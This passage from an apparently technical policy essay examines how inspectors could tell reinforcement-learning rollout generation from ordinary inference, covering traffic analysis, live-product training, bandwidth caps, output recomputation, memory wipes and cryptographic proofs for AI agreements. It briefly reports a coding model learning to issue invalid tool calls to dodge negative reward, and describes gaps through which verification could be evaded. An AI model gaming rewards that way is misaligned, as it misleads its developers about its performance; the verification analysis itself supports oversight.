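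The high accuracies therefore don't carry over to rollouts that are sent as finished files. An observer may be able to tell that a machine isn't streaming, but batch services and many enterprise applications don't stream either. Also, every recording in the test by Pouryousef and colleagues came from a model on a known list, while a real network carries plenty of traffic that doesn't match anything on the list.

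The methods might work better on agent rollouts whose sandboxes are elsewhere on the network, since those rollouts exchange messages throughout the task. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a system called AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect, at identifying which agent program had produced a recording. But an observer who recognized a coding agent still wouldn't know whether its work went to a customer or a trainer.

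If extra training changes a model's traffic fingerprint, the fingerprint of streamed rollouts might drift over a long run in a way that most customer traffic doesn't. Successive versions of the policy differ much less than the two Qwen models did, so an observer would probably have to compare traffic from days apart. This is speculative, and a company that regularly updates its chatbot would produce some drift too.

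### Linking many machines

An observer who can see only one worker sees it download some files from a storage service and upload others. A machine that evaluates saved models and stores the transcripts does the same. The observer can't tell whether other machines received the same download, or whether anyone used the upload to produce the next download.

Someone who sees 50 workers, the storage service and the trainer could follow the whole loop. The same update reaches all 50 workers, one reader collects their output files, and a new update then comes from that reader. Grail's six-minute windows would give 240 of these rounds a day. After a few hundred rounds, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation, but a shared timetable for downloads and backups could still explain the pattern.

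A better test is whether late uploads delay the next weight update. INTELLECT-2's trainer needed a full batch of checked rollouts for each step. The batch was ready about 22 minutes after the weight broadcast in the run with shorter answers and 29 minutes after in the run with longer ones. If a network fault cut off half the workers in such a run, the next set of weights would probably arrive late. A fault during an evaluation that runs alongside training would have no such effect, because training doesn't normally wait for the results. An observer with a wide enough view could therefore use accidental outages to tell rollout generation from evaluation, which isn't possible from weight downloads alone.

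The test would fail on grail's current design. Miahi and Belilovsky describe a trainer that keeps a store of rollouts from several windows and draws on it continuously, without waiting for new ones. A short interruption to the uploads might therefore not change the timing of the updates.

There seems to be no published attempt to find rollout workers by linking their traffic or by any other encrypted-traffic method. In the closest experiment, by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier tried to identify which of ten categories a small team of AI agents' task belonged to, using the traffic between the agents and their model. With traffic from one agent, it was right 66.5% of the time for teams whose members all talked to each other and 78% for teams with a central planner. With traffic from up to four agents, these figures rose to 84.3% and 85.9%.

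A wider view helped, but the researchers already knew which agents belonged to the same team. An inspector would have to work out which machines belong to the same run, which is the hardest part of the job. The classifier also depended on how the team was organized. When the researchers trained it on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

### Who could see the whole loop, and at what cost

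A cloud provider can link machines only within its own network, and the trainer may be in a building that no provider owns.

The storage host can see more. Grail passes both its weight updates and its rollouts through the same Cloudflare storage service, so Cloudflare could in principle see which accounts write and read each file without opening it. An internet carrier or an intelligence agency could combine records from many networks, but would miss traffic on private links.

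The run's coordinator has the most complete list of workers. INTELLECT-2's central orchestrator knew the workers' network addresses and received regular signals that they were still running. A regulator could obtain such records if the developer cooperates or the law compels it. Grail publishes its training metrics live and records its participants on a blockchain, so anyone can discover that the run exists without traffic analysis.

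To find a run that someone is trying to hide, an outside observer would have to record the connections of many innocent people and companies. McDonald and Bar Or name internet providers and governments among the attackers that could exploit encrypted chatbot traffic. These are also the parties most likely to see traffic across several clouds. If they kept the size and timing of every packet to find rollout workers, they would hold the same data that can reveal the topic of a private conversation.

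The records could omit the token-by-token pattern, because linking downloads with uploads takes only the endpoints, total size, and start and end times of each large transfer. But a group of 16 rollouts may be only 1 MB and an adapter 5 MB, so a size threshold low enough to include them would also include people's photographs. Even these reduced records would show which companies deal with each other.

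*Detecting Shadow AI* lists further drawbacks of relying on traffic analysis for a related problem, finding unapproved AI agents on a company's computers. Someone has to capture traffic along its path and train a detector for each agent and provider. Even then, the result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or person responsible.

A first test on rollouts could avoid most of the privacy problem by using volunteers. Participants in an open run could record the time, size and destination of their own transfers, and other volunteers could do the same for batch jobs, evaluations and customer service. Researchers would then mix the records, remove the labels, and measure how many rollout workers a detector finds and how many others it mislabels as rollout workers.

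## When one computation both serves a customer and produces training data

Every signal described so far depends on a rollout worker doing something that an ordinary server doesn't. But companies also train on answers that ordinary servers generated for customers. Those servers may do nothing unusual, because the company chooses its training data afterwards.

### Two identical answers

Suppose two programmers, both customers of the same coding assistant, send it the same prompt at the same moment. The service runs the requests on two identical chips holding the same weights, and happens to use the same random seed for both. Both programmers get the same code, token for token. The chips run the same prefill and decode, so counters and power meters give the same readings apart from noise. Neither chip downloads anything, and each answer goes straight to the programmer who asked for it.

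An hour later, the company deletes the first answer and stores the second, with a note that the programmer kept the code. The next day, the trainer computes gradients from the second answer.

Only the second answer is training data, but nothing distinguished the two until after both had arrived. A detector that uses earlier readings has to give them the same label, so it gets one wrong. A more sensitive instrument wouldn't help, because there was no difference yet to measure.

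Bayes' rule makes the limit exact:

odds after the reading = odds before × P(reading | trained on) / P(reading | discarded)

For the two answers, the ratio of probabilities is 1, so the reading doesn't change the odds. If the company trains on 30% of its answers, the best estimate for either one stays at 30%. The ratio can differ from 1 if the plan to train changes something in advance, such as the number of copies of the prompt, or if the later choice depends on something measurable, such as length when the company keeps only short answers.

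An inspector could also watch the company's storage, but services keep conversations for many reasons besides training, such as showing users their history, finding bugs and investigating abuse. The company might also train a model on a stored answer long after saving it, or never.

Dedicated rollout workers have a milder version of this problem, because trainers discard many rollouts. *ROSE* describes one run in which the workers generated up to 5.7 times as many rollouts in a step as the batch size required. But the operator generated all of them for training, so an inspector who labelled the machines "training" would be nearly right.

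### Training on live product use

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, trains two of its models on customers' reactions. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

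0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. (The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things.)

The method needs outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average request rate, 25 to 33 million requests would arrive in that time, though Cursor doesn't say how many it trained on. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

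Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its larger coding model. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then runs its usual evaluations and releases the new version if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency by 10.3%.

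Cursor ran into a problem similar to the example of the two programmers. Its model, Composer, often issues tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail, because that avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by training on the invalid calls as negative examples. Outputs it had previously discarded became training data, with no change to how the GPUs generated them.

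Customers' settings can have the same effect. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. Zed, a competing editor, trains its edit prediction model only on permissively licensed open-source code from users who opt in. Two customers can therefore send the same request and get the same answer, but their settings determine whether the company may train on it.

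Other developers can build similar systems with open-source software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of the accept-or-reject loop. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, put the policy behind an ordinary inference interface and let users' own agent programs call it. The system turns an agent's main responses into training examples. Side requests, such as those for organizing the agent's memory, go to the same model but produce no training data. The feedback for an answer comes from what happens next, such as a user's correction or a failed test, so it doesn't exist when the model writes the answer. The team tested the personal-assistant part on simulated users.

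In *Sleep-Time Training* (2026), the gap between generation and training is longer. The system collects a personal agent's interactions during the day and updates its weights while the user is away. It repairs attempts before training on them, so it is unclear whether the original answer counts as training data. This test also used an invented user and lasted four days.

### One fleet for customers and rollouts

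When customer requests and rollouts share a fleet, they are still separate computations, even if they use the same software or the same GPU. Someone with the operator's logs could tell them apart, but labeling the whole machine as a server or a rollout worker no longer makes sense.

Customer serving and rollout generation already share much of their software. The model developer Arcee uses NVIDIA's Dynamo to serve customers, and Cognition, which makes coding agents, used it to route inference across several clusters while training its SWE-1.7 model. NVIDIA leaves every training decision to a separate program, including whether a rollout is recent enough to use, so Dynamo's logs couldn't show which of Cognition's rollouts that program accepted.

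According to Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a developer with its own trainer gets what is "still a normal inference deployment", plus a few additions for reinforcement learning. In *AstraFlow* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), rollout generation is a service independent of both the trainer and the component that manages the data. The services can run in different regions and on different kinds of hardware. A company that operated only the rollout service might never learn which rollouts anyone trained on.

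Companies also have a financial reason to share GPUs, since they buy enough for the busiest hour and leave many idle the rest of the time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that when few people were using the previous model, Composer 1.5, the company moved some of that model's GPUs to the Composer 2 training run.

*ROSE* lets the two jobs share a GPU. When its developers replayed a day of production requests on eight H800 GPUs, the computing units were only 18.9% busy on average. Their system keeps a customer-facing model and a rollout model in the same GPU's memory and switches between them. The GPU works on rollouts only when it can still meet its response-time targets for customers, which can be as tight as 50 milliseconds per token. A detector that reads counters once a second, like Rahman and Tajdari's, would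 often measure both jobs in a single reading. In tests, sharing made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as in systems limited to their own GPUs, and the replayed customer traffic still met those targets.

Two models in memory might look suspicious, but companies also put several customer-facing models on one GPU to save money.

Ant Group's platform lends out whole GPUs instead. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a company that sells rollout generation alongside online, asynchronous and batch inference. They studied a week of traffic to 1,100 GPUs that serve less popular models. They estimated that other work could use up to 38% of the GPU time if the customer's model could return within seconds, but less than 8% if it took four minutes.

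In their replay, half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, and customers reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day, but most of the idle time was in stretches of more than an hour. An inspector who checked one of these GPUs once could find it either serving customers or generating rollouts. The design also lets a new rollout worker copy its weights from a worker that already has them, so logs from a central storage service wouldn't record that transfer. Shi and colleagues haven't yet tested the rollout part of the system from end to end. *RLBoost* (2025) also runs rollouts on spare capacity, using GPUs that a cloud provider can take back at short notice.

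### Other inference that feeds training

Other kinds of training besides reinforcement learning also use a model's output. A model can write synthetic data, which are examples for another model, or a later version of itself, to learn from. *ASTRA* (2026) uses generated records of multi-step tool use for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

Rejection fine-tuning trains a model only on successful attempts. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it as a first stage, with feedback from running the code. This raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 11% to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. During rejection fine-tuning, the model that writes the attempts can keep the same weights, so an inspector might find no repeated weight downloads.

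Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one. In its simplest form, the stronger model answers a list of questions and the weaker one trains on the answers. A developer can buy those answers from another company as an ordinary customer. The seller's GPUs then serve a customer and produce training data in the same computation. The seller may not know this, since its records would show only paid requests.

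Many developers also use a model as a judge. In *OpenClaw-RL*, a judge model votes several times on each answer, giving +1, −1 or 0 each time, and the majority vote becomes the reward. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says in the Sequoia interview that developers may split a complicated judgement into separate ones, such as style and factual accuracy. The trainer may need the judge's score but not its text. A company that checks the quality of its customer-service chatbot could send the same requests to a judge and never train on the results.

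| Use of inference | Does the generating model need new weights during the run? | What does the trainer learn from? | Could the same computation serve a customer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated rollout generation | Yes | Rollouts and their scores | Not normally |
| Training on live product use | Yes | Answers and users' reactions | Yes, always |
| Synthetic data and rejection fine-tuning | No | Generated examples, often filtered | Yes, if the developer reuses customers' answers |
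| Distillation from purchased answers | No | The stronger model's answers | Yes, the customer is the developer |
| Judging | No | Scores | Yes, if the score also serves as a quality check |

### How much can outsiders and records still establish?

The two identical answers show that some outputs are impossible to classify from outside, but they don't show that such outputs are common. Most rollouts are probably not customer requests. For example, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2's main reinforcement learning run used simulated coding sessions, with several attempts at each prompt. Cursor ran these sessions with a separate copy of its product's backend to make them as realistic as possible.

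Dzhulgakov explains that developers run simulations instead of simply using live sessions because group sampling needs many attempts at the same task. A simulation can run 16 or even 128, while a real user provides only one. Bad attempts also annoy customers when they happen in the product, whereas in a simulation they just waste some GPU time. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) likewise describes a deployed agent as getting one attempt and one piece of feedback, after which the user may move on. Cassano adds that live training currently leaves GPUs idle for long periods, and that it can only improve a model that is already good enough for people to use.

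Dedicated rollout workers also need frequent weight updates and, as Gholipour and colleagues note, numerical results that match the trainer's. An observer with enough access can look for signs of both.

Training on live traffic still requires updating the weights of the model being served. At Cursor's pace, Composer could get four or five new versions a day and Tab at least twelve, far more often than models are usually released. Such frequent updates are decent evidence that the service as a whole feeds training, but an observer can't tell from them which answers are used. If half the customers had opted out and their requests looked like everyone else's, the chance that the company could train on any given answer would still be 50%.

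Training software has to keep track of its data, so its records can settle some of these cases. Composer 2's trainer saved groups of rollouts with their advantages and the version of the policy that generated them, so that the run could resume after a failure. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a production coding agent that sends its requests to what looks like an ordinary commercial interface. The policy being trained generates every reply behind that interface, and an adapter records the exact tokens and where they came from. An inspector could use records like these to count the outputs that entered training, which no sensor on the rollout workers could do. A disclosure rule could require developers to keep such records.

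However, records can prove that a company trained on an answer much more easily than they can prove it didn't. If an answer is missing from the training log, the company may have discarded it, edited the log or trained on a copy elsewhere. The company could also train on a stored answer after the inspection. Deleting the answer would prevent that, but an inspector would struggle to confirm that no copy survives. Zed, for example, says that it discards code and prompts after each request and that its model providers have agreed to do the same. Even after deletion, the customer could still train on its own copy.

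The reply is fairly strong for a rule aimed at large, dedicated reinforcement learning runs, because their rollout workers have to behave unlike customer servers in at least some respects and their operators know what the machines are for. It is much weaker for a rule that counts all inference whose output later enters training. An inspector can't measure that total from outside and would have to rely on records from the developer and from every customer who bought answers to train on.

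Developers don't seem to have published what share of their training data comes from live use, so the size of this gap is unknown. Cassano hopes live training will become a much larger part of the process. He also expects the time between updates to grow as agents take on longer tasks, which would make new versions look more like ordinary product releases.

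## Checking which model ran: bandwidth limits, recomputed outputs and proofs

With the signals described so far, an observer has to guess what a machine's work is for. Researchers who plan for international agreements on AI often propose instead that the operator declare what its machines will run, and that inspectors either make other work impractical or check that the machines did what the operator declared. Kimpson's current probe, which compares a chip with a recording of permitted work, is one such check. Other methods concern how much data the machines exchange and whether the declared model produced the data they sent out.

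### Capping the traffic between machines

In a trainer, many copies of the model process different data and then combine their gradients, which copies that serve customers don't need to do. An interconnect limit therefore allows enough bandwidth for text but not for gradients.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype from two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100-gigabit link. A program on each server counted the bytes and reported every 15 seconds. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB/s during training and about 10 kB/s during inference, a 100,000-fold difference.

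Their estimate for a much larger model, DeepSeek's R1 with 671 billion parameters, gives a similar ratio. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, and in that time a group of chips sends and receives a full set of gradients at two bytes per parameter:

2 × 1.34 TB / 10 s ≈ 270 GB/s

For inference, 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens a second need only

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s between servers, which is too slow for their training runs to have finished in a reasonable time. The heaviest inference they tried, image generation, peaked at about 700 kB/s. They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps before synchronizing. It cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronization still caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which their alarm caught.

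The right level for the cap is less clear. The estimate for R1 is already above 1 MB/s, and it assumes compact text. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a much lower cap of 100 kB/s for a rack with the computing power of about 100 H100s. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month with the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, which works out to about 6,200 tokens a second per rack, or some 20 kB/s. But that average covers a whole fleet, including any chips that were training or idle, whereas the R1 figure describes a busy group of chips. The R1 estimate is about 70 times higher, so a cap based on the fleet average could throttle a busy service.

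Like a chatbot server, a rollout worker stays under such a cap because it has no gradients to share. The worker in the earlier example returns 80 kB/s, less than a tenth of the proposed 1 MB/s, and compressed weight updates fit under that cap too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that the mechanism may not work against it or LoRA training. Clymer argues that caps alone might hardly slow reinforcement learning, because most of its work is inference, which a cap permits.

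Ordinary servers also break the cap when they load a model. At 1 MB/s, the prototype's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (140 GB at two bytes per parameter) would take 39 hours to transfer, and R1 would take more than two weeks. Any workable cap therefore needs an exception for loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that inspectors could average the traffic over a longer period, allow infrequent bursts, or require the weights to go first to a server they trust, which would confirm that the model is permitted and then pass it on.

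A bandwidth limit that applies to average traffic or allows bursts might also let through a new version of a policy now and then. A trusted server would block each new version unless inspectors approved it, and at Qwen-CUA's pace they would have to approve one every seven minutes. But using a trusted server involves more than measuring traffic, because inspectors also check which model each machine receives.

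### A fixed model and a changing one

If an operator must declare a model and run only that model, a rollout worker will soon stop matching the declaration because training keeps updating its weights. The mismatch occurs even if the worker's power use, traffic and requests all look like those of ordinary inference serving.

This lets inspectors test directly whether the declared model produced a given answer from a given prompt. A bandwidth cap can't help with that because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, it can't distinguish one model's inference from another's.

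The test only works if the rules also limit how often an operator may change its declaration. Otherwise a developer could honestly declare every version of its policy and pass every check. A strict limit would also affect some ordinary services, such as Cursor, which can release several versions of Composer to its customers in a day.

Training data generated by a fixed model would also pass the test. This includes synthetic data, answers sold for distillation and the stored answer in the example of the two programmers.

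### Recomputing outputs, step by step

Output recomputation tests the declaration on a random sample of the machine's work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full system for doing this between rival states. For a single answer, it works roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares the model, along with the software and settings that affect its output.
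2. Network taps, which are devices on the cables in and out of a group of machines, capture all the traffic.
3. The taps compute a hash of each stretch of traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic itself and can't alter it later without the hashes revealing the change.
4. At any later time, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator feeds the matching records into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre, which check them against the hashes.
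6. Those computers run the declared model on the recorded prompt.
7. They compare the result with the recorded answer and release only a short verdict.

If the operator can't produce a record that matches its hash, the operator fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the inspector investigates, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. A rollout worker should fail this comparison, because it wasn't running the declared weights.

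Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the answers came from some other model and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of missing every one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Reducing that chance to about 5% takes 300 checks if p is 1%, and 30,000 if p is 0.01%. This assumes that each check has a clear result.

Cankaya argues that the inspector doesn't need to catch every violation. An operator who wants to keep cheating secret fails if the inspector catches it even once, so it has reason to comply as long as

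chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

That deterrent weakens if the operator can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment. But treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, so Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

### Recording traffic when neither side trusts the other

The inspector needs to know that the operator hasn't falsified the records, and the operator needs to know that the taps aren't leaking its weights or its customers' conversations. Neither can rely on a chip the other supplied. Cankaya mentions research in which a hidden flaw changed only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

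*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes a gateway device that relies on optics to get around this. The device hashes all traffic between the data centre's network and the outside world. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of whatever the device sends to the inspector. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the device sent the inspector nothing else.

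The gateway also closes some less obvious ways of passing information. It overwrites the free fields in network headers with random numbers that both sides helped choose, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. At the time they had only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second.

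In the later system overview, Cankaya suggests placing taps around groups of a few hundred chips. Three sets of isolated computers would check the records, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and they would release a verdict only once all three sets agreed. The hardware that re-runs the model would receive the prompt but not the recorded answer, so a compromised machine couldn't just copy it. Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

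It is still unclear how much of the traffic anyone can recompute. Besides prompts and answers, the cables carry administrators' logins, file transfers and the messages that coordinate the machines, and the operator would have to account for these too.

### Why two honest runs can differ

A chip adds up long lists of numbers to compute each entry of a matrix product, and it rounds along the way, so the order of the additions affects the result. In the BF16 format, whole numbers between 256 and 512 go up in steps of two. This means that

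(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

because adding 1 to 256 rounds back down to 256. (Chips usually add in a finer format, which makes such differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.) The order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip was processing at the same time.

A re-run therefore produces slightly different probabilities for the next token. This usually doesn't change which token the model picks. Occasionally, though, two tokens have such close probabilities that rounding changes which one the model picks, and an honest server then fails an exact comparison.

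Inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches for this reason, and within that tolerance they can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate change. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much unchecked information this leaves room for. They start from an earlier test with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. A free choice among that many tokens carries about 17 bits. When inspectors knew the random seed, the checks left less than 0.5% of that capacity open:

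0.005 × 17 bits ≈ 0.1 bits per token

For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second in the worst case. That is orders of magnitude more than they estimate for the other gaps left in their design.

The tolerance might also let early updates to a policy go undetected. A single update can leave about 99% of the stored weights unchanged, so the first few versions after the declared model might differ from it by no more than rounding does. The changes build up during a run, and recomputation should then detect them, but there seem to be no published figures on how many updates this takes.

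The best remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many inference programs already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. DeepSeek has released software whose results don't depend on what else is in the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. An operator would still have to log details such as the software version, the random seeds and how it divided the model between chips.

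The tools that inspectors need may become common anyway, because exact agreement between workers and trainer also helps reinforcement learning cope with policy lag.

### How strict the checks would have to be

Clymer proposes three stricter measures and thinks that any one of them would probably slow training substantially with today's algorithms:

| Measure | Threshold | Why Clymer chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
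| Accounting for computation or memory | More than 95% of what the declared machines have | Inspectors may overlook about 5% of a developer's chips anyway, so a smaller gap adds little |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | At 100 kB/s, even 3 GB of weights takes more than eight hours to arrive |
| Output recomputation | Hidden capacity below 0.01% | Reinforcement learning already gets worse when the trainer can use only a sixteenth of the rollouts |

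To account for computation or memory, inspectors first use recomputation to confirm that the declared model produced the recorded answers. They then measure how many GPU-hours or how much memory those answers needed, and compare this with what the machines have:

unaccounted share = 1 − (resources the declared work needs) / (resources available)

Undeclared rollouts would have to use server capacity that the inspector hasn't accounted for. Arithmetic capacity is hard to account for because decoding uses so little of it. The matrix units in the decode-only chips mentioned earlier were busy 2.9% of the time, so counting arithmetic operations would leave about 97% of that capacity unexplained even if the operator were honest. Memory looks more promising because weights and KV caches can take up most of it, and the inspector can ask the operator to fill the rest with known data.

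A memory wipe goes further and fills all of the memory. The operator loads random-looking data that takes some work to generate, and the inspector asks for the values at random positions. The deadline is too short to generate the values again or fetch them from elsewhere, so correct answers show that the data is in memory and has replaced whatever was there before. The operator then reloads the approved model through a fast channel that doesn't count towards the bandwidth cap.

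The wipe has to be extremely thorough. A 1 GB model in a rack of 100 B100 GPUs, with 192 GB of memory each, would occupy only

1 GB / (100 × 192 GB) ≈ 0.005%

of the memory, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99% of it. Clymer rates this as possibly impractical, partly because inspectors may not know about all the memory in a machine. Time is another obstacle. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and their solid-state drives hours, which rules out a wipe every few minutes with current methods. The interval would also have to be shorter than the time the smallest useful weight update takes to arrive, and developers keep making those updates smaller.

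Clymer puts the hidden capacity of current recomputation prototypes at about 1%, and Cankaya and colleagues put it at just under 0.5%. Either figure would have to fall by a factor of 50 to 100 to reach the threshold, a reduction that probably requires exactly repeatable inference.

Clymer originally wrote that none of the three measures was obviously feasible at short notice. A later note at the end of the summary is more optimistic, calling memory accounting and output recomputation "probably workable", with prototypes of some of the measures expected within a few months. In a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools unready for deployment.

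The thresholds are rough. Clymer derived them from published results and estimates after about a week of work, and nobody seems to have tested them against a real reinforcement learning run. Clymer also guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work despite such measures, but expects this to be wrong if AI systems are doing the research quickly.

### Proofs that need no re-run

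Cryptography could replace the re-run altogether. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash, and then supplies a short proof that those weights produced a particular answer. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the weights. The TOPLOC proofs in INTELLECT-2 take far less computation to produce, but the inspector needs the weights and has to repeat some of the model's computation to check them.

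Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that uses zkSNARKs. These are short proofs that the result of a computation is correct, and they can hide some of the data involved. They could be used to assure customers that an intermediary hasn't substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

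The proofs still take a lot of compute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a proving speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving every token from a service that generates 10,000 tokens a second would take about 91 H100s.

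Proving only a random sample of answers would take much less computing. If a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the answer, then 1% of extra computing is enough to prove one answer in 7,000 to 9,500. A service that gives 10 million answers a day could then prove more than 1,000 of them daily. If 1% of the answers came from an undeclared model, 1,000 random checks a day would miss all of them on only about one day in 23,000. The operator would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the inspector had chosen.

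A rollout worker could truthfully prove that the latest policy generated a rollout, so a proof alone would not expose it. INTELLECT-2's workers supplied evidence of this kind. The commitments to model weights would be more revealing, because a company that registers new weights every seven minutes is almost certainly training.

The proof also covers only one answer, so an inspector learns nothing from it about other work on the same chip and would still need taps or accounting. Cankaya treats proofs as a second option, which could replace the isolated computers if it becomes the better choice.

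### Whether to verify inference first

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario and set of policy recommendations by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a hypothetical 2029 agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Verification starts with inference-only checks, which confirm that monitored machines run only permitted models, and later moves on to verified training.

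There are practical reasons for this order. David (in Somerville) expects that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down, because they couldn't verify what went on inside. Inference checks would let the machines go back to serving customers. They are also easier to build. Cankaya notes that taps for inference can surround a few hundred chips at a time, while taps for training would have to surround up to the whole cluster or capture traffic on its fastest internal links.

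Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach, but doesn't call it useless or argue for a rush into training verification. The disagreement is partly about which agreements will be possible. Inference-only checks suit a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on computation, is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue.

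Reinforcement learning makes this choice more important. Under inference-only rules, a worker in a small safety experiment fails the check just as one in a secret frontier run does, because neither is running a permitted fixed model. That is fine if the agreement bans all training, but if it allows some, inspectors need a way to approve a model that keeps changing.

The developer could commit to every version of the policy and record which version generated each rollout, as some trainers already do for their own purposes. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of rollouts with the right versions. They would also have to repeat some of the weight updates to confirm that each version came from the previous one through permitted training.

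Verifying training would use much of the same equipment as verifying inference, including the hashes, the isolated computers and the software for repeatable inference. Work on verifying inference would therefore still be useful if a later agreement allowed some training. But the larger taps and the checks on weight updates would be new, so Lui's caution is reasonable if governments might want such an agreement soon.

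### Which machines these checks can reach

Nearly all of these checks assume a data centre that the operator has declared and that inspectors can enter and equip:

| Check | What it needs on site | Does it reach scattered or consumer machines? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interconnect limit | A trustworthy meter or limiter on every link between groups of chips | No |
| Output recomputation with taps | Taps on every cable, stored traffic, isolated computers and physical security | No |
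| Accounting for computation or memory | A full list of the hardware, plus recomputation | No |
| Memory wipes | Known hardware, a timing device nearby and a fast channel for reloading | No |
| Cryptographic proofs | An operator that commits to its weights and produces proofs | Only if the owner cooperates |

Physical access matters even for a simple cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype ran as software on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable" in that form. Clymer thinks governments could install secure physical limiters with a year's preparation. Cankaya's system needs guards or cameras, controlled entry, and sensors to detect radio and sound signals, since an operator could bypass a tap with any other link to the outside.

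Nobody could do this for the volunteers' computers in a run like INTELLECT-2, or for gaming PCs in people's homes. A cloud provider might install taps in its own buildings, but they would cover only its part of a run. The volunteers' proofs go to the run's coordinator, so an inspector would need the coordinator's cooperation to use them.

Clymer's 95% threshold also depends on how many chips inspectors never find. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%. Clymer expects AI chips to be easier to count than missiles and assumes that about 5% could stay hidden. If 15% stayed hidden, those chips would have three times as much computing power as the accounting would leave unexplained at the monitored sites.

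## What this means for cloud reporting, compute thresholds and disclosures

Inspectors can rarely enter data centres, so most rules on AI training rely on what cloud providers record and what developers report. Reinforcement learning makes both records less reliable, because a provider may not recognize rollout generation as part of training, and a developer may leave it out of the training compute it reports.

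### What cloud providers would report

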